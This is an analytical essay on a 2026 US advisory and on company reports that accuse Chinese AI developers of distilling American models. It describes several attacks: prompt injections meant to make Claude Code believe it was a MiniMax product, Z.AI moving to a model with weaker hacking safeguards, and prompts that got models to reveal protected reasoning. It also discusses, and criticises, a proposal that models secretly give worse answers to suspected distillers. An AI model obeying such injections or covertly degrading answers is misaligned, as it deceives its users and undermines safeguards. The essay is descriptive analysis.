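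The advisory's central claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' strategy for developing AI. This is a much stronger claim than saying that they distil on a large scale, because a company could do that and still owe most of its progress to its own research. The agencies infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the only total they give is "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" for all six companies since late 2024. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion would be less than 0.1 per cent of that. Volume is a poor measure of distillation's importance, since a small set of good examples can matter a great deal late in training, so even large volumes wouldn't show that distillation is the core of the strategy. To show that, the agencies would need to estimate how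 good the Chinese models would have been without it, which they don't do.

The agencies also judge that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". In standard US intelligence usage, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out that being aware of the campaigns is different from directing them, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the advisory that the Chinese state had directed or coordinated anything. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* described the practice as "tacitly encouraged" by Beijing, which is a stronger claim than the agencies' own. There is little doubt that Beijing was aware in the last few months before the advisory, because Washington had raised the matter with it in April and again in Chengdu in July. It would be more informative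 to know whether Chinese officials knew in 2024 or 2025, but the agencies do not separate that period from the later one.

### The charges against each company

The advisory is unusually detailed for a public document of this kind. The table keeps the agencies' names for the American models, including some odd names.

| Company | Period | US models named | Capabilities sought | Chinese models said to have benefited |
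|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-4 Nano, GPT-4 Mini; Grok 4; Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4, Claude 3.7; previews of Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro | Reasoning; legal work; agentic functions; question answering; coaching; creative and occupational writing | R1, V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 Thinking, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 3.7; GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 Codex, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3, GPT-oss-20b; Grok Code Fast-1; Nano Banana, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Flash-Image | Software engineering; mathematics; supervised fine-tuning; reinforcement learning | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 |
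| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude-4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet; GPT-5 | Software engineering; customer-service dialogue; creating images and characters; combining training methods | Qwen family |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4, Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro | Reasoning traces; software engineering; supervised fine-tuning; reinforcement learning | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1 Codex, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini; Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.1, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 | Coding; agentic functions | Step 4 |
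| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5; Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning | Z.AI's own models |

The advisory names two companies, StepFun and Z.AI, that Anthropic had not accused in February or June and OpenAI had not accused in its February memo.

The advisory's entry on Alibaba doesn't corroborate Anthropic's June letter to senators. The letter reported a campaign in the spring of 2026, the largest Anthropic knew of, but the entry dates Alibaba's distillation to late 2025 and doesn't mention the later campaign. The agencies may have seen a different operation, or may not have been ready to endorse Anthropic's attribution.

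The MiniMax entry covers more than distillation. The agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write, analyse and refine its own software. Chinese companies are forbidden this access, but using Claude to fix code is not the same as training a model on its output. The agencies also say MiniMax used prompt injections (instructions slipped into the text that a model reads) to try to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. They don't explain why, but MiniMax may have wanted training examples in which the assistant did not call itself Claude.

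### Transfer stations and other routes

American companies do not sell access to Chinese developers, so much of the advisory explains how the requests got through. According to the agencies, some went to the American companies' own APIs through accounts that hid who was behind them. Others went through intermediaries, either cloud providers, which offer several developers' models to their own customers, or aggregators, which give software a single connection to many models. The agencies say some aggregators automatically obscure the details that would identify the user.

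Transfer stations are intermediaries set up to get around the restrictions. Their operators hold accounts with American providers, sell access to customers who cannot open accounts themselves, and relay the customers' requests. The providers see only the operators' accounts. According to SecureWorld, the stations charge a fraction of the official price and bypass Chinese access controls as well as American ones.

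This arrangement makes attribution harder. A provider that traces suspicious traffic to a transfer station still has to work out which of the station's customers sent it. The operator also handles every request and response, and could in principle keep copies and sell them. A developer who bought them could train on Claude's answers without having sent Claude any requests. Since many of a station's customers are not distilling, its traffic is evidence of distillation only when the requests look like an attempt to collect training data.

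The agencies say the Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. Sharing subscriptions is mainly a way to save money, because an API customer pays for every token, while a subscriber pays a flat monthly fee for heavy use within limits. SecureWorld reports that the agencies singled out StepFun for using pools of employees' accounts to access models.

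The companies allegedly managed all these routes with central software that chose among them by price, removed identifying data, and switched routes when a provider blocked one. Many businesses also use software to switch between AI providers when one is down or another is cheaper. Removing identifying data and pooling accounts to get around regional limits are harder to explain innocently, and all these practices together are more incriminating than any one of them alone.

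The agencies also say the companies tested answers to detect whether a provider was deliberately making them worse. This testing is relevant to one of the agencies' recommendations.

### Checking the DeepSeek entry against the calendar

The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Most of the twelve did not exist when DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies also date R1 to early 2025. But DeepSeek kept updating both models, and Fortune (2026) dates V3's successor, V4, to April 2026, so the names "R1" and "V3" can refer to much later versions.

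| US model on DeepSeek's list | Release | First DeepSeek version that could plausibly have used it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Original V3 and R1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1 update, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
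| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, about two weeks later, or the V3 updates of September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

OpenAI has never released models called "GPT-4 Mini" or "GPT-4 Nano". The first could be GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025. The second is presumably GPT-4.1 nano, also from April 2025.

The original R1 could have drawn on at most three of the twelve models: GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini. The updated R1 of May 2025 could account for Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews, which fits the suspicions some developers voiced about Gemini when the update appeared. The later V3 versions could account for the rest. Readers who take "R1" to mean the model that startled the markets in January 2025 will misjudge what it could have learned from.

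Later versions do not explain the dates, however. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so nobody could have distilled them by mid-2025. Grok 4, released on 9 July, is borderline. Either the campaign lasted longer than the agencies say, or the list includes models that DeepSeek did not distil in that period. The first seems more likely, since V3.2 came out in December 2025 and DeepSeek had no obvious reason to stop collecting data in the summer. That would be a simple drafting error, but it is in the same sentence as the accusation, and neither the three agencies nor the companies they worked with seem to have caught it.

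DeepSeek's list oddly omits OpenAI's o1, the most obvious candidate if DeepSeek took the original R1's reasoning abilities from an American model, as the agencies say. R1 is a reasoning model, and in January 2025 people compared it with o1, then the leading reasoning model, which OpenAI had offered in preview since September 2024. The three listed models that existed before R1 can explain their steps when asked, but OpenAI had not trained them, as it had o1, to work through problems at length before answering.

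DeepSeek may still have distilled American models. Just Security reports that as early as 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek take large volumes of data through OpenAI's API. That fits the agencies' starting date and the older GPT models on the list. The most plausible version of the charge is that DeepSeek made some use of GPT-4o for the first R1 and used a wider range of teacher models for the later versions.

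### Duplicates, an old model and a free one

The dates in the other entries are mostly plausible. All the American models in the StepFun entry were available between late 2025 and early 2026. The newest, GPT-5.2, came out in December 2025, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models. The MiniMax entry has one apparent contradiction, because Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, a few weeks after MiniMax released M2. An update, M2.1, would explain the discrepancy, since MiniMax released it in December, which is still late 2025. Claude Opus 4.8 was in service by early June 2026, so Z.AI could have collected data from it by mid-2026.

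Moonshot's list is the longest and untidiest. CyberScoop counted eighteen models, but two are duplicates. "Nano Banana" is a nickname for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image, and "Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking" is Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning switched on. The remaining sixteen include GPT-3, from 2020. OpenAI shut down the original versions of GPT-3 in January 2024, and by mid-2025 any developer had far better models to distil. The agencies may have meant a successor such as GPT-3.5.

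The entry for gpt-oss-20b raises a question about licences, because OpenAI released the model's weights in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence that does not forbid building a competing model. According to a news story reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2025), OpenAI said developers could download the weights for free, train them further and run them in their own environments. Moonshot therefore did not need an account, a transfer station or permission to learn from gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI clearly expected strangers to retrain the model, because its paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) studied what would happen if someone did so with bad intentions.

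The agencies nevertheless list gpt-oss-20b, alongside Claude and Gemini, among the models that Moonshot used in a "widespread distillation campaign". Perhaps they listed every American model that they found Moonshot using as a teacher, whether or not the use broke any rules. If so, the length of the list overstates the misconduct, and it could include other permitted uses that are harder to spot. Removing gpt-oss-20b alone makes little difference, because it leaves fifteen models that Moonshot was not free to distil.

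### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

The agencies write that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data to train its Kimi-K3 model". Kratsios had made the same accusation in July, and researchers had objected that the two models were released too close together for this.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend the model for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew it from customers everywhere, according to The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026). On 30 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026). Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026).

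The two launches were 38 days apart, and the public could use Fable 5 on only about 19 of those days, roughly three in June and sixteen in July. The 15 days in the joke by Moonshot's Randy Xian left out June, but even 19 days left time only for late additions to K3. The agencies don't specify whether "significant" describes the amount of data or its effect on the model.

Latent Space's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5* also reports that Anthropic said at the launch that it might route some prompts related to distillation to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. If this defence worked, some of what Moonshot collected as Fable's output came from the older model, which is not on Moonshot's list. A later version of K3 would have had more time to benefit from Fable, but the agencies do not mention one. Their other specific claim about Moonshot, that it used GPT-4o data for Kimi K2, is more plausible because OpenAI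 released GPT-4o fourteen months before Moonshot released K2.

### The $5.6 million

After R1 appeared, many people repeated that DeepSeek had trained a leading model for $5.6 million. The Next Web called it the number that made the company a global story. In the advisory, the agencies call the figure misleading because it leaves out "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation". They cite DeepSeek's technical report on V3 as the source of the figure.

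That report states quite precisely what the figure covers. DeepSeek added up the hours that its Nvidia H800 chips spent on the final training of V3 and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 hours × $2 = $5,576,000

DeepSeek used 2,664,000 of these hours for the initial training, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model could handle, and 5,000 for the supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that followed. DeepSeek wrote in the same report that the total excluded its earlier research and its experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excluded salaries and the price of the chips. The figure is an estimate of the computing cost of one successful training run for V3, not for R1, which DeepSeek trained afterwards from the V3 base model.

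The agencies are right that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the cost of any distilled data, but they are less fair in calling it misleading without mentioning DeepSeek's own list of exclusions. The people who quoted $5.6 million as the price of developing a leading model did the most to mislead the public.

If DeepSeek bought the answers, their cost would barely change the total of $5.6 million. That figure refers to V3, which came out in December 2024, before nine or ten of the twelve models on DeepSeek's list. OpenAI then charged $10 per million tokens of output from GPT-4o, so ten billion tokens would have cost $100,000, less than 2% of $5.6 million, and the prompts would have added somewhat more. To spend as much on GPT-4o's answers as on computing, DeepSeek would have had to buy about 560 billion tokens of them, while the agencies speak of "billions" for all six companies over nearly two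 years.

The "true cost" is large only if it includes what the American companies spent to create the models that gave the answers. The agencies probably mean this, and it is a reasonable complaint about free-riding, but it is not an expense that DeepSeek concealed. SecureWorld notes that the agencies did no cost accounting themselves and only cited DeepSeek's published number against it.

Developers mostly use a teacher's answers in the last stage of training, which took 5,000 of the 2,788,000 hours in the breakdown, or about $10,000 worth. Distilled examples may have saved DeepSeek the considerable trouble and expense of writing its own, but they could not have replaced much of the $5.6 million of computing. They could have replaced more if DeepSeek had also used large amounts of American output in the initial training, but the agencies don't say that it did.

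### What the agencies published and what they withheld

In their published conclusions, the agencies named the developers and the models on both sides, gave approximate dates, listed the skills sought and described the methods fairly fully. The company entries include no request logs, account details, samples of the suspicious prompts or breakdown of exchanges by company. The agencies did not say how they knew that a given company had trained a given model on the data. The only source footnoted in the DeepSeek entry is DeepSeek's technical report.

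Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government had found "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones. The company entries don't mention these either, though outsiders could have checked them more easily than anything else.

According to SecureWorld, the advisory found that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours and that DeepSeek asked models to narrate their reasoning step by step. Anthropic had reported both in February. The agencies also cite industry disclosures about networks of tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. Where the agencies repeat a company's findings, their endorsement adds some weight if they saw the logs, but it isn't independent evidence. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) describes the investigation as heavily championed by OpenAI and Anthropic.

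Still, some details suggest that the agencies had sources other than American providers. If Moonshot ran gpt-oss-20b on its own machines, no American provider would have seen it do so. The information must then have come from a view into Moonshot, from the records of an intermediary that also hosted the model, or from some public trace of its use. The skills listed for DeepSeek, such as "API rule-driven tasks" and "Writing using CoT drafts", also read more like labels on internal datasets than like categories an outsider would invent. The agencies may have had intelligence that they could not publish without exposing a source. That would be an understandable reason for silence, and the advisory would be stronger than it looks. But the public would have to trust the agencies about the strongest evidence, and they got some of the dates that can be checked wrong.

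None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, The Next Web reported. Beijing rejected the charges the next day.

### Detecting distillers

The agencies asked American AI companies to do three things at once: detect distillation, give suspected distillers altered answers, and share intelligence.

To detect distillation, the agencies recommend that providers watch for accounts whose use is out of proportion to their subscription, new accounts that reach their maximum use immediately, and individual accounts that send requests at the rate of a large business. They also recommend looking for groups of accounts with similar registration or payment details and matching patterns of activity. According to SecureWorld, the agencies describe volumes of thousands to millions of requests on a single topic, which they say far exceed legitimate use.

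They are surely right at the top of that range, but less clearly so at the bottom. An insurance company sorting 50,000 old claims might open an account, reach its limit on the first day and send near-identical prompts for a week. A laboratory that tests models also sends thousands of questions on one subject. The signals work better in combination, as when hundreds of accounts with the same payment details all target one narrow skill.

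### Worse answers in secret

The agencies' second recommendation, which attracted the most attention, is that providers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful to them. According to SecureWorld, the agencies suggest shallower reasoning, a different but still correct line of reasoning, and changes of style. All three exploit the fact that a student model is trained to reproduce every token of the teacher's response. Shallower reasoning leaves out the steps that are most valuable to learn. Unusual routes to the right answer and arbitrary changes of style make the examples less consistent, so the teacher's normal method is harder for the student to learn.

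Providers would not tell users that their accounts had been downgraded, because a distiller who found out would switch to another account. But the agencies say providers should inform AI safety researchers and outside evaluators of any changes.

A customer whom the provider wrongly suspected would receive altered answers without knowing it. Changes of style would usually do little harm, but shallower reasoning could do a lot, because customers pay for the strongest models to get help with hard problems. A software company might ask for a security review and receive one that misses a flaw. A business comparing suppliers might conclude that the model is worse than it is and buy another. Both would pay full price. A customer who is refused outright can complain or go elsewhere, but one who receives a slightly worse answer will probably blame the prompt. The Next Web objected that a government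 body was advising companies to degrade service for people against whom they had proved nothing.

Distillers are rare among a provider's customers, so a detector with too low a threshold could flag more honest customers than distillers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a provider's 100,000 accounts belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 90 distillers and 999 honest customers. If it still caught 90 distillers but wrongly flagged only one honest customer in 10,000, it would flag about ten honest customers. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the measure as intended for "high-confidence" malicious requests, which suggests something like the second case, but the agencies' own summary mentions only "suspected" attempts.

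The agencies say the Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers they buy to detect such countermeasures. An alteration therefore has to be small enough to pass those checks but large enough to spoil the training data. Ordinary customers seldom run such checks, so those the provider flagged by mistake are less likely than the distillers to notice a degraded answer. By publishing the recommendation, the agencies also alerted distillers to it, and SecureWorld remarks that legitimate heavy users may now wonder about their own answers too.

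Altered responses still have some use, because a distiller who has to test every batch of answers and throw some away spends more money and gets less data. Blocking an account may do little to hinder a distiller who has another one ready. But the case for altering responses is much better when a provider has strong evidence against an account than when it merely finds the usage strange.

### Sharing what the companies know

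The third recommendation is that model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators compare what they see. A distiller who spreads requests over five services may look like a modest customer on each. If the services matched their records, they would find the same payment details or sequence of prompts in several places and see the real volume of requests. Of the three measures, this one best fits the conduct the agencies describe, because the alleged campaigns depend on no single company seeing all the requests.

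It also requires the most from competitors. SecureWorld notes that the agencies did not specify who would bring the companies together or what legal protection they would have. Fear of antitrust law had already kept the companies from sharing much about distillation, and an advisory cannot change the law. If one provider wrongly suspected a customer, sharing could also lead all the others to suspect that customer.

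## What the AI companies reported in September 2026

Ten days after the joint advisory, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that the companies had also been warning the authorities. The warnings whose official recipients are known came earlier. OpenAI sent its memo about DeepSeek to the House Select Committee on China in February, and Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee about Alibaba in June. In September both companies reported publicly, Anthropic in a long report on the misuse of its models on 10 September and OpenAI in a description of a single campaign on 30 September.

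The companies have probably told officials more in private. Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it had "shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners, where appropriate", but it did not name the authorities or say which cases it had passed on. The director of the NSA had been under orders since June to work with companies on this problem, so the agency had very likely seen some of Anthropic's findings before it issued the advisory, though Anthropic does not describe any such briefing.

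### Seven developers, 190 million exchanges

Anthropic's report covers seven kinds of misuse, from espionage to dating scams, and ends with distillation. Anthropic wrote that since February it had disrupted campaigns by seven developers based in China. It had already accused four of them, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba. The other three are Z.AI (which Anthropic calls Zhipu, the company's name in China), the phone maker Xiaomi, and SenseTime, which is best known for facial recognition.

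| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Accounts | Main uses of Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million | Nearly 5,000 in one pool, more in a second | Reasoning traces for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7; help with research and training software |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 | 5,380 in one network | Answering Kimi's customers; reasoning traces |
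| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 | Not stated | Answering DeepSeek's customers; reasoning traces |
| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 | 273 over ten days | Reasoning traces; cleaning and grading training data |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 | Over 1,500 | Answering recorded requests from Xiaomi's users; grading |
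| SenseTime | Not stated | Not stated | – | Not stated | Writing distillation software; running training |
| MiniMax | Not stated | Not stated | – | Not stated | Collecting other people's conversations with Claude |

The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume the traffic lasted from the start of May to the end of July.

The five totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times what Anthropic reported in February, and Alibaba accounts for almost four-fifths of them. The totals are a poor guide to who distilled most intensively because Anthropic counted over very different periods. DeepSeek sent more than three times as many requests per day as Moonshot, on average. Anthropic did not explain its choice of periods, and the comparison is unfair to DeepSeek if Anthropic picked its busiest fortnight.

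The Alibaba figure is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's letter to the senators, in which the company reported 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or 640,000 a day. Even if all of those fell in May or later, about 122 million would remain for the eight weeks from 6 June to the end of July, or 2.2 million a day. Alibaba may have more than tripled its traffic just as Anthropic accused it before the Senate, or Anthropic may have later traced to Alibaba many requests it had missed in June. Anthropic's statement that the traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day is compatible with both explanations. If the explanation is better tracing, some of the reported growth since February is probably due to improved detection.

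The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how many training examples a developer obtained. A model working as an agent on a programming task sends a new request after almost every step, so one task can take dozens of exchanges. According to Anthropic, Z.AI used most of its requests to clean reasoning traces it had already collected. Moonshot passed on requests from its own customers and is known to have kept only some of the responses. The training sets must have been much smaller than 190 million examples, though even a few per cent of that number would be a very large collection.

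### How Anthropic could know

Anthropic claims high confidence in its attributions, as it did in February, but this time it described its method only in general terms. It published no logs but said it looks for irregular activity in the metadata and tries to trace whole networks of accounts to one organisation instead of banning accounts one at a time.

However, the case descriptions include details that are unlikely to have come from account records alone. Anthropic wrote that SenseTime's staff used Claude to write their distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, and that Alibaba used Claude to develop its internal systems for building models. An engineer who asks Claude for help with such software shows Anthropic the code, and quite possibly the name of the model being trained. Xiaomi's requests contained users' conversations with its own model, MiMo, and few people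 outside Xiaomi would have had large numbers of those conversations.

In February, Anthropic could see what the developers asked for but had to guess what they did with the responses. If its staff have since read the developers' training code, they have much less to guess. Anthropic does not confirm that they read it, but this would explain how the company could name three versions of Qwen.

It could also explain how the joint advisory came to include details that seemed to come from inside the Chinese companies. If engineers pasted their work into Claude, an American company could have supplied them, and the agencies would not have needed an intelligence source in China.

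The developers shared suppliers. When Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts it had linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic therefore had to divide traffic from the same accounts among competing developers, but it did not explain how it did so or how large the error might be.

Anthropic also accused transfer stations of opening accounts with fake or stolen credit cards and often using API keys stolen from legitimate customers. This accusation goes beyond a breach of its terms of use, because those customers would be victims of an ordinary crime. *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, 2026) called the Chinese campaigns "hacking attempts", which describes the theft of keys better than it describes distillation. But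 the accusation is mainly against the stations' operators. A developer who buys access from a station may not know, or may prefer not to ask, whose keys the station uses.

### Customers who got Claude without knowing it

According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, most of them to Opus, the line of Claude models below Fable. Most of the accounts it used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted reasoning traces from them for training. DeepSeek allegedly did much the same with selected customers who used its models through other companies' programming tools, including Anthropic's own Claude Code.

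This would give a distiller varied and realistic prompts from paying customers, so its developers wouldn't have to invent them. The requests are also harder to recognise as distillation because each one is a real task that somebody wants done. Customers would have credited Kimi with any answers they liked.

The customers had reason to object, because they thought they were using a Chinese model and some of what they sent was sensitive. According to Anthropic, one user who was probably affiliated with the Chinese military loaded data from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu to analyse one person's movements. An engineer working for a large state-owned enterprise revealed internal code and working credentials from several Chinese companies. DeepSeek's customers included engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police force, and an IT operator whose requests exposed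 credentials for a Russian government database. If Anthropic is right, two Chinese developers delivered confidential material from Chinese state bodies to an American company that shares intelligence with its government, and Beijing would have reason to stop the practice whatever it thinks of distillation.

Anthropic said it did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers. The customers could not easily find out by rereading the answers they had received, because a model trained on Claude's responses may well sound like Claude. Moonshot's server records would settle the matter.

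Xiaomi allegedly saved its users' conversations with MiMo and later put the same requests to Claude, producing new examples for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It is not accused of showing Claude's answers to those users. Anthropic wrote that Xiaomi "may" have offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model, and then extended it, partly to gather such conversations, because most of the requests to Claude began just as the trial was ending. The timing fits, but companies run free trials to attract users anyway. The conversations included names, contact information and company data from hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages.

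### Z.AI's interest in hacking skills

Most of the campaigns targeted abilities with obvious commercial value, such as programming and long tasks for agents. According to Anthropic, Z.AI also targeted the ability to break into computer systems. Before releasing the GLM 5.3 model, its researchers turned public collections of software vulnerabilities into "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to hack a practice system. They then needed a strong model to solve the challenges so that they could train their own model on the solutions.

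Z.AI's employees first tried Claude Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model, which has stricter safeguards on hacking than Opus. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards spoiled enough of the results that the employees gave up on Fable. According to Anthropic, they switched to another American company's leading model, which it did not name, "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". They used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade that model's answers.

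This account suits Anthropic because it makes Fable look good and a competitor look careless. But Anthropic also admits that Z.AI used an Anthropic model as the grader. A developer can combine models from several companies, so strict safeguards on one model only help if comparable models have them too. Anthropic gave no separate count for the hacking campaign and did not report whether it made GLM 5.3 better at hacking.

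In the introduction to its report, Anthropic wrote that only one of its misuse cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class (Mythos models are not open to the general public). It described that case as distillation, and Z.AI's abandoned attempt is the only one in the chapter that targeted Fable. Anthropic had seen no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview.

Two days earlier, the NSA, CISA and the FBI had said that Moonshot took "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's section on Moonshot covers May to July, which includes the whole period between Fable's launch and K3's, but names only one model, Opus. Anthropic published a selection of cases, so it may have left something out. Moonshot could also have got Fable's answers from a reseller without Anthropic noticing. Still, the omission of Fable counts against the agencies' most prominent claim about K3, because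 Anthropic was better placed than anyone to notice such copying and had every commercial reason to announce that a competitor had copied its best model.

### Conversations bought from third parties

Every campaign for which Anthropic's report gives a count depended on accounts, which Anthropic can close. But a developer can do without accounts by buying conversations that other people have already had with Claude or GPT.

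The sellers include transfer stations, other companies' apps, and services that route requests to many models. Some save users' conversations, often without the users' knowledge, and sell the copies.

Anthropic wrote that SenseTime's training material included conversations of this kind from third-party data vendors. MiniMax allegedly set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to it. The service sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not even offering MiniMax's own. Anthropic concluded that MiniMax built it to harvest conversations for training. That is a reasonable suspicion, but MiniMax may just have wanted the revenue. Chinese users will pay for American models, and a well-known AI company reselling a competitor's service against that competitor's rules would want to hide its involvement. Anthropic did not report seeing the service's conversations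 in MiniMax's training data.

Blocking accounts does little against this trade. The requests come from unrelated people with unrelated tasks, so they lack the repetition and narrow focus that reveal a distillation campaign. The buyer never contacts the provider. By the time a conversation goes on sale, the provider has already answered the requests in it and perhaps been paid in full. Closing a transfer station stops it from collecting more conversations but doesn't recover the ones it has sold. Even perfect enforcement of the regional bans wouldn't be enough, because apps and routing services in permitted countries can keep records too.

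Martindale suggested that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, while the buying of third-party conversations is harder to catch. This seems right about the buying, but looks optimistic about direct attacks, given how quickly Alibaba's traffic moved to new accounts after a ban.

Nobody has published a figure for the size of the trade. Anthropic gave no volume for SenseTime's purchases or MiniMax's service, and no prices or number of vendors. The 50,000 transactions that congressional investigators found on a Chinese shopping site were sales of access, and it is unknown how many of those sellers also sell their records. Anthropic's report also describes a single account, which it identified as a reseller's relay, that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A few hundred such relays could produce millions of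 conversations a year, but that is a guess about capacity, not evidence of sales.

Bought conversations are also worse training material in some ways. The buyer gets whatever people happened to ask, and cannot concentrate on a particular skill or have the teacher model grade a student model's work. The file normally contains only what the user saw, which is the answer and at most a summary of the reasoning. A developer who wants the full reasoning still has to send its own requests.

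### OpenAI's account of 30 September

At the end of the month, OpenAI disclosed a campaign that targeted its models' reasoning. It said in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that operators had manipulated the models into reproducing protected reasoning in readable form. The operators did not break OpenAI's encryption, compromise a database or get direct access to stored conversations, so this was not a leak of other customers' data.

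CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI first saw a small amount of this activity on 1 July. It grew gradually until 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern. By 28 July the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation that day.

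These numbers are tiny compared with Anthropic's. At the peak rate Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, 16,000 exchanges would take about eight minutes. But OpenAI was counting only prompts designed to extract reasoning, and a leading model's full reasoning is more valuable than an ordinary answer. If most of the 16,000 prompts succeeded, they would have yielded more examples in two days than the 10,750 that the researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University worked with in 2024.

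Each user also sent only four requests on average over the two days. Four requests would not set off any of the heavy-use alarms that the agencies recommended. OpenAI could connect the users only because their prompts had the same unusual purpose.

OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the activity was related, and it attributed only a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot. It did not say how many of the 15,000 users were in that cluster. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the attribution, and OpenAI told the publication that it would share nothing more "for security reasons". OpenAI gave less detail than Anthropic did in February.

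If the attribution is correct, Moonshot wanted most of this material for something other than the first version of Kimi K3, which it released in mid-July, more than a week before the activity peaked. The peak came just after Kratsios accused Moonshot by name on 22 July, so a public accusation from the White House evidently did not deter the operators.

OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened controls on sign-ups and its infrastructure, expanded its network monitoring, and fixed the bug that made the method possible. It said other companies' models had the same weakness, and it passed the details to groups including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which AI companies share safety information.

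### Interests and independent support

Both companies gain if people believe their accusations. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) noted that the gap between Chinese and American models was shrinking just as businesses were questioning Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) argued that K3 threatened these two companies more than it did Nvidia, because Kimi models perform at or near the level of the best. An accusation of copying makes the cheaper product look illegitimate, and the allegation about forwarded requests gives Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers a reason to leave. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, though he also said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, as Willison reports.

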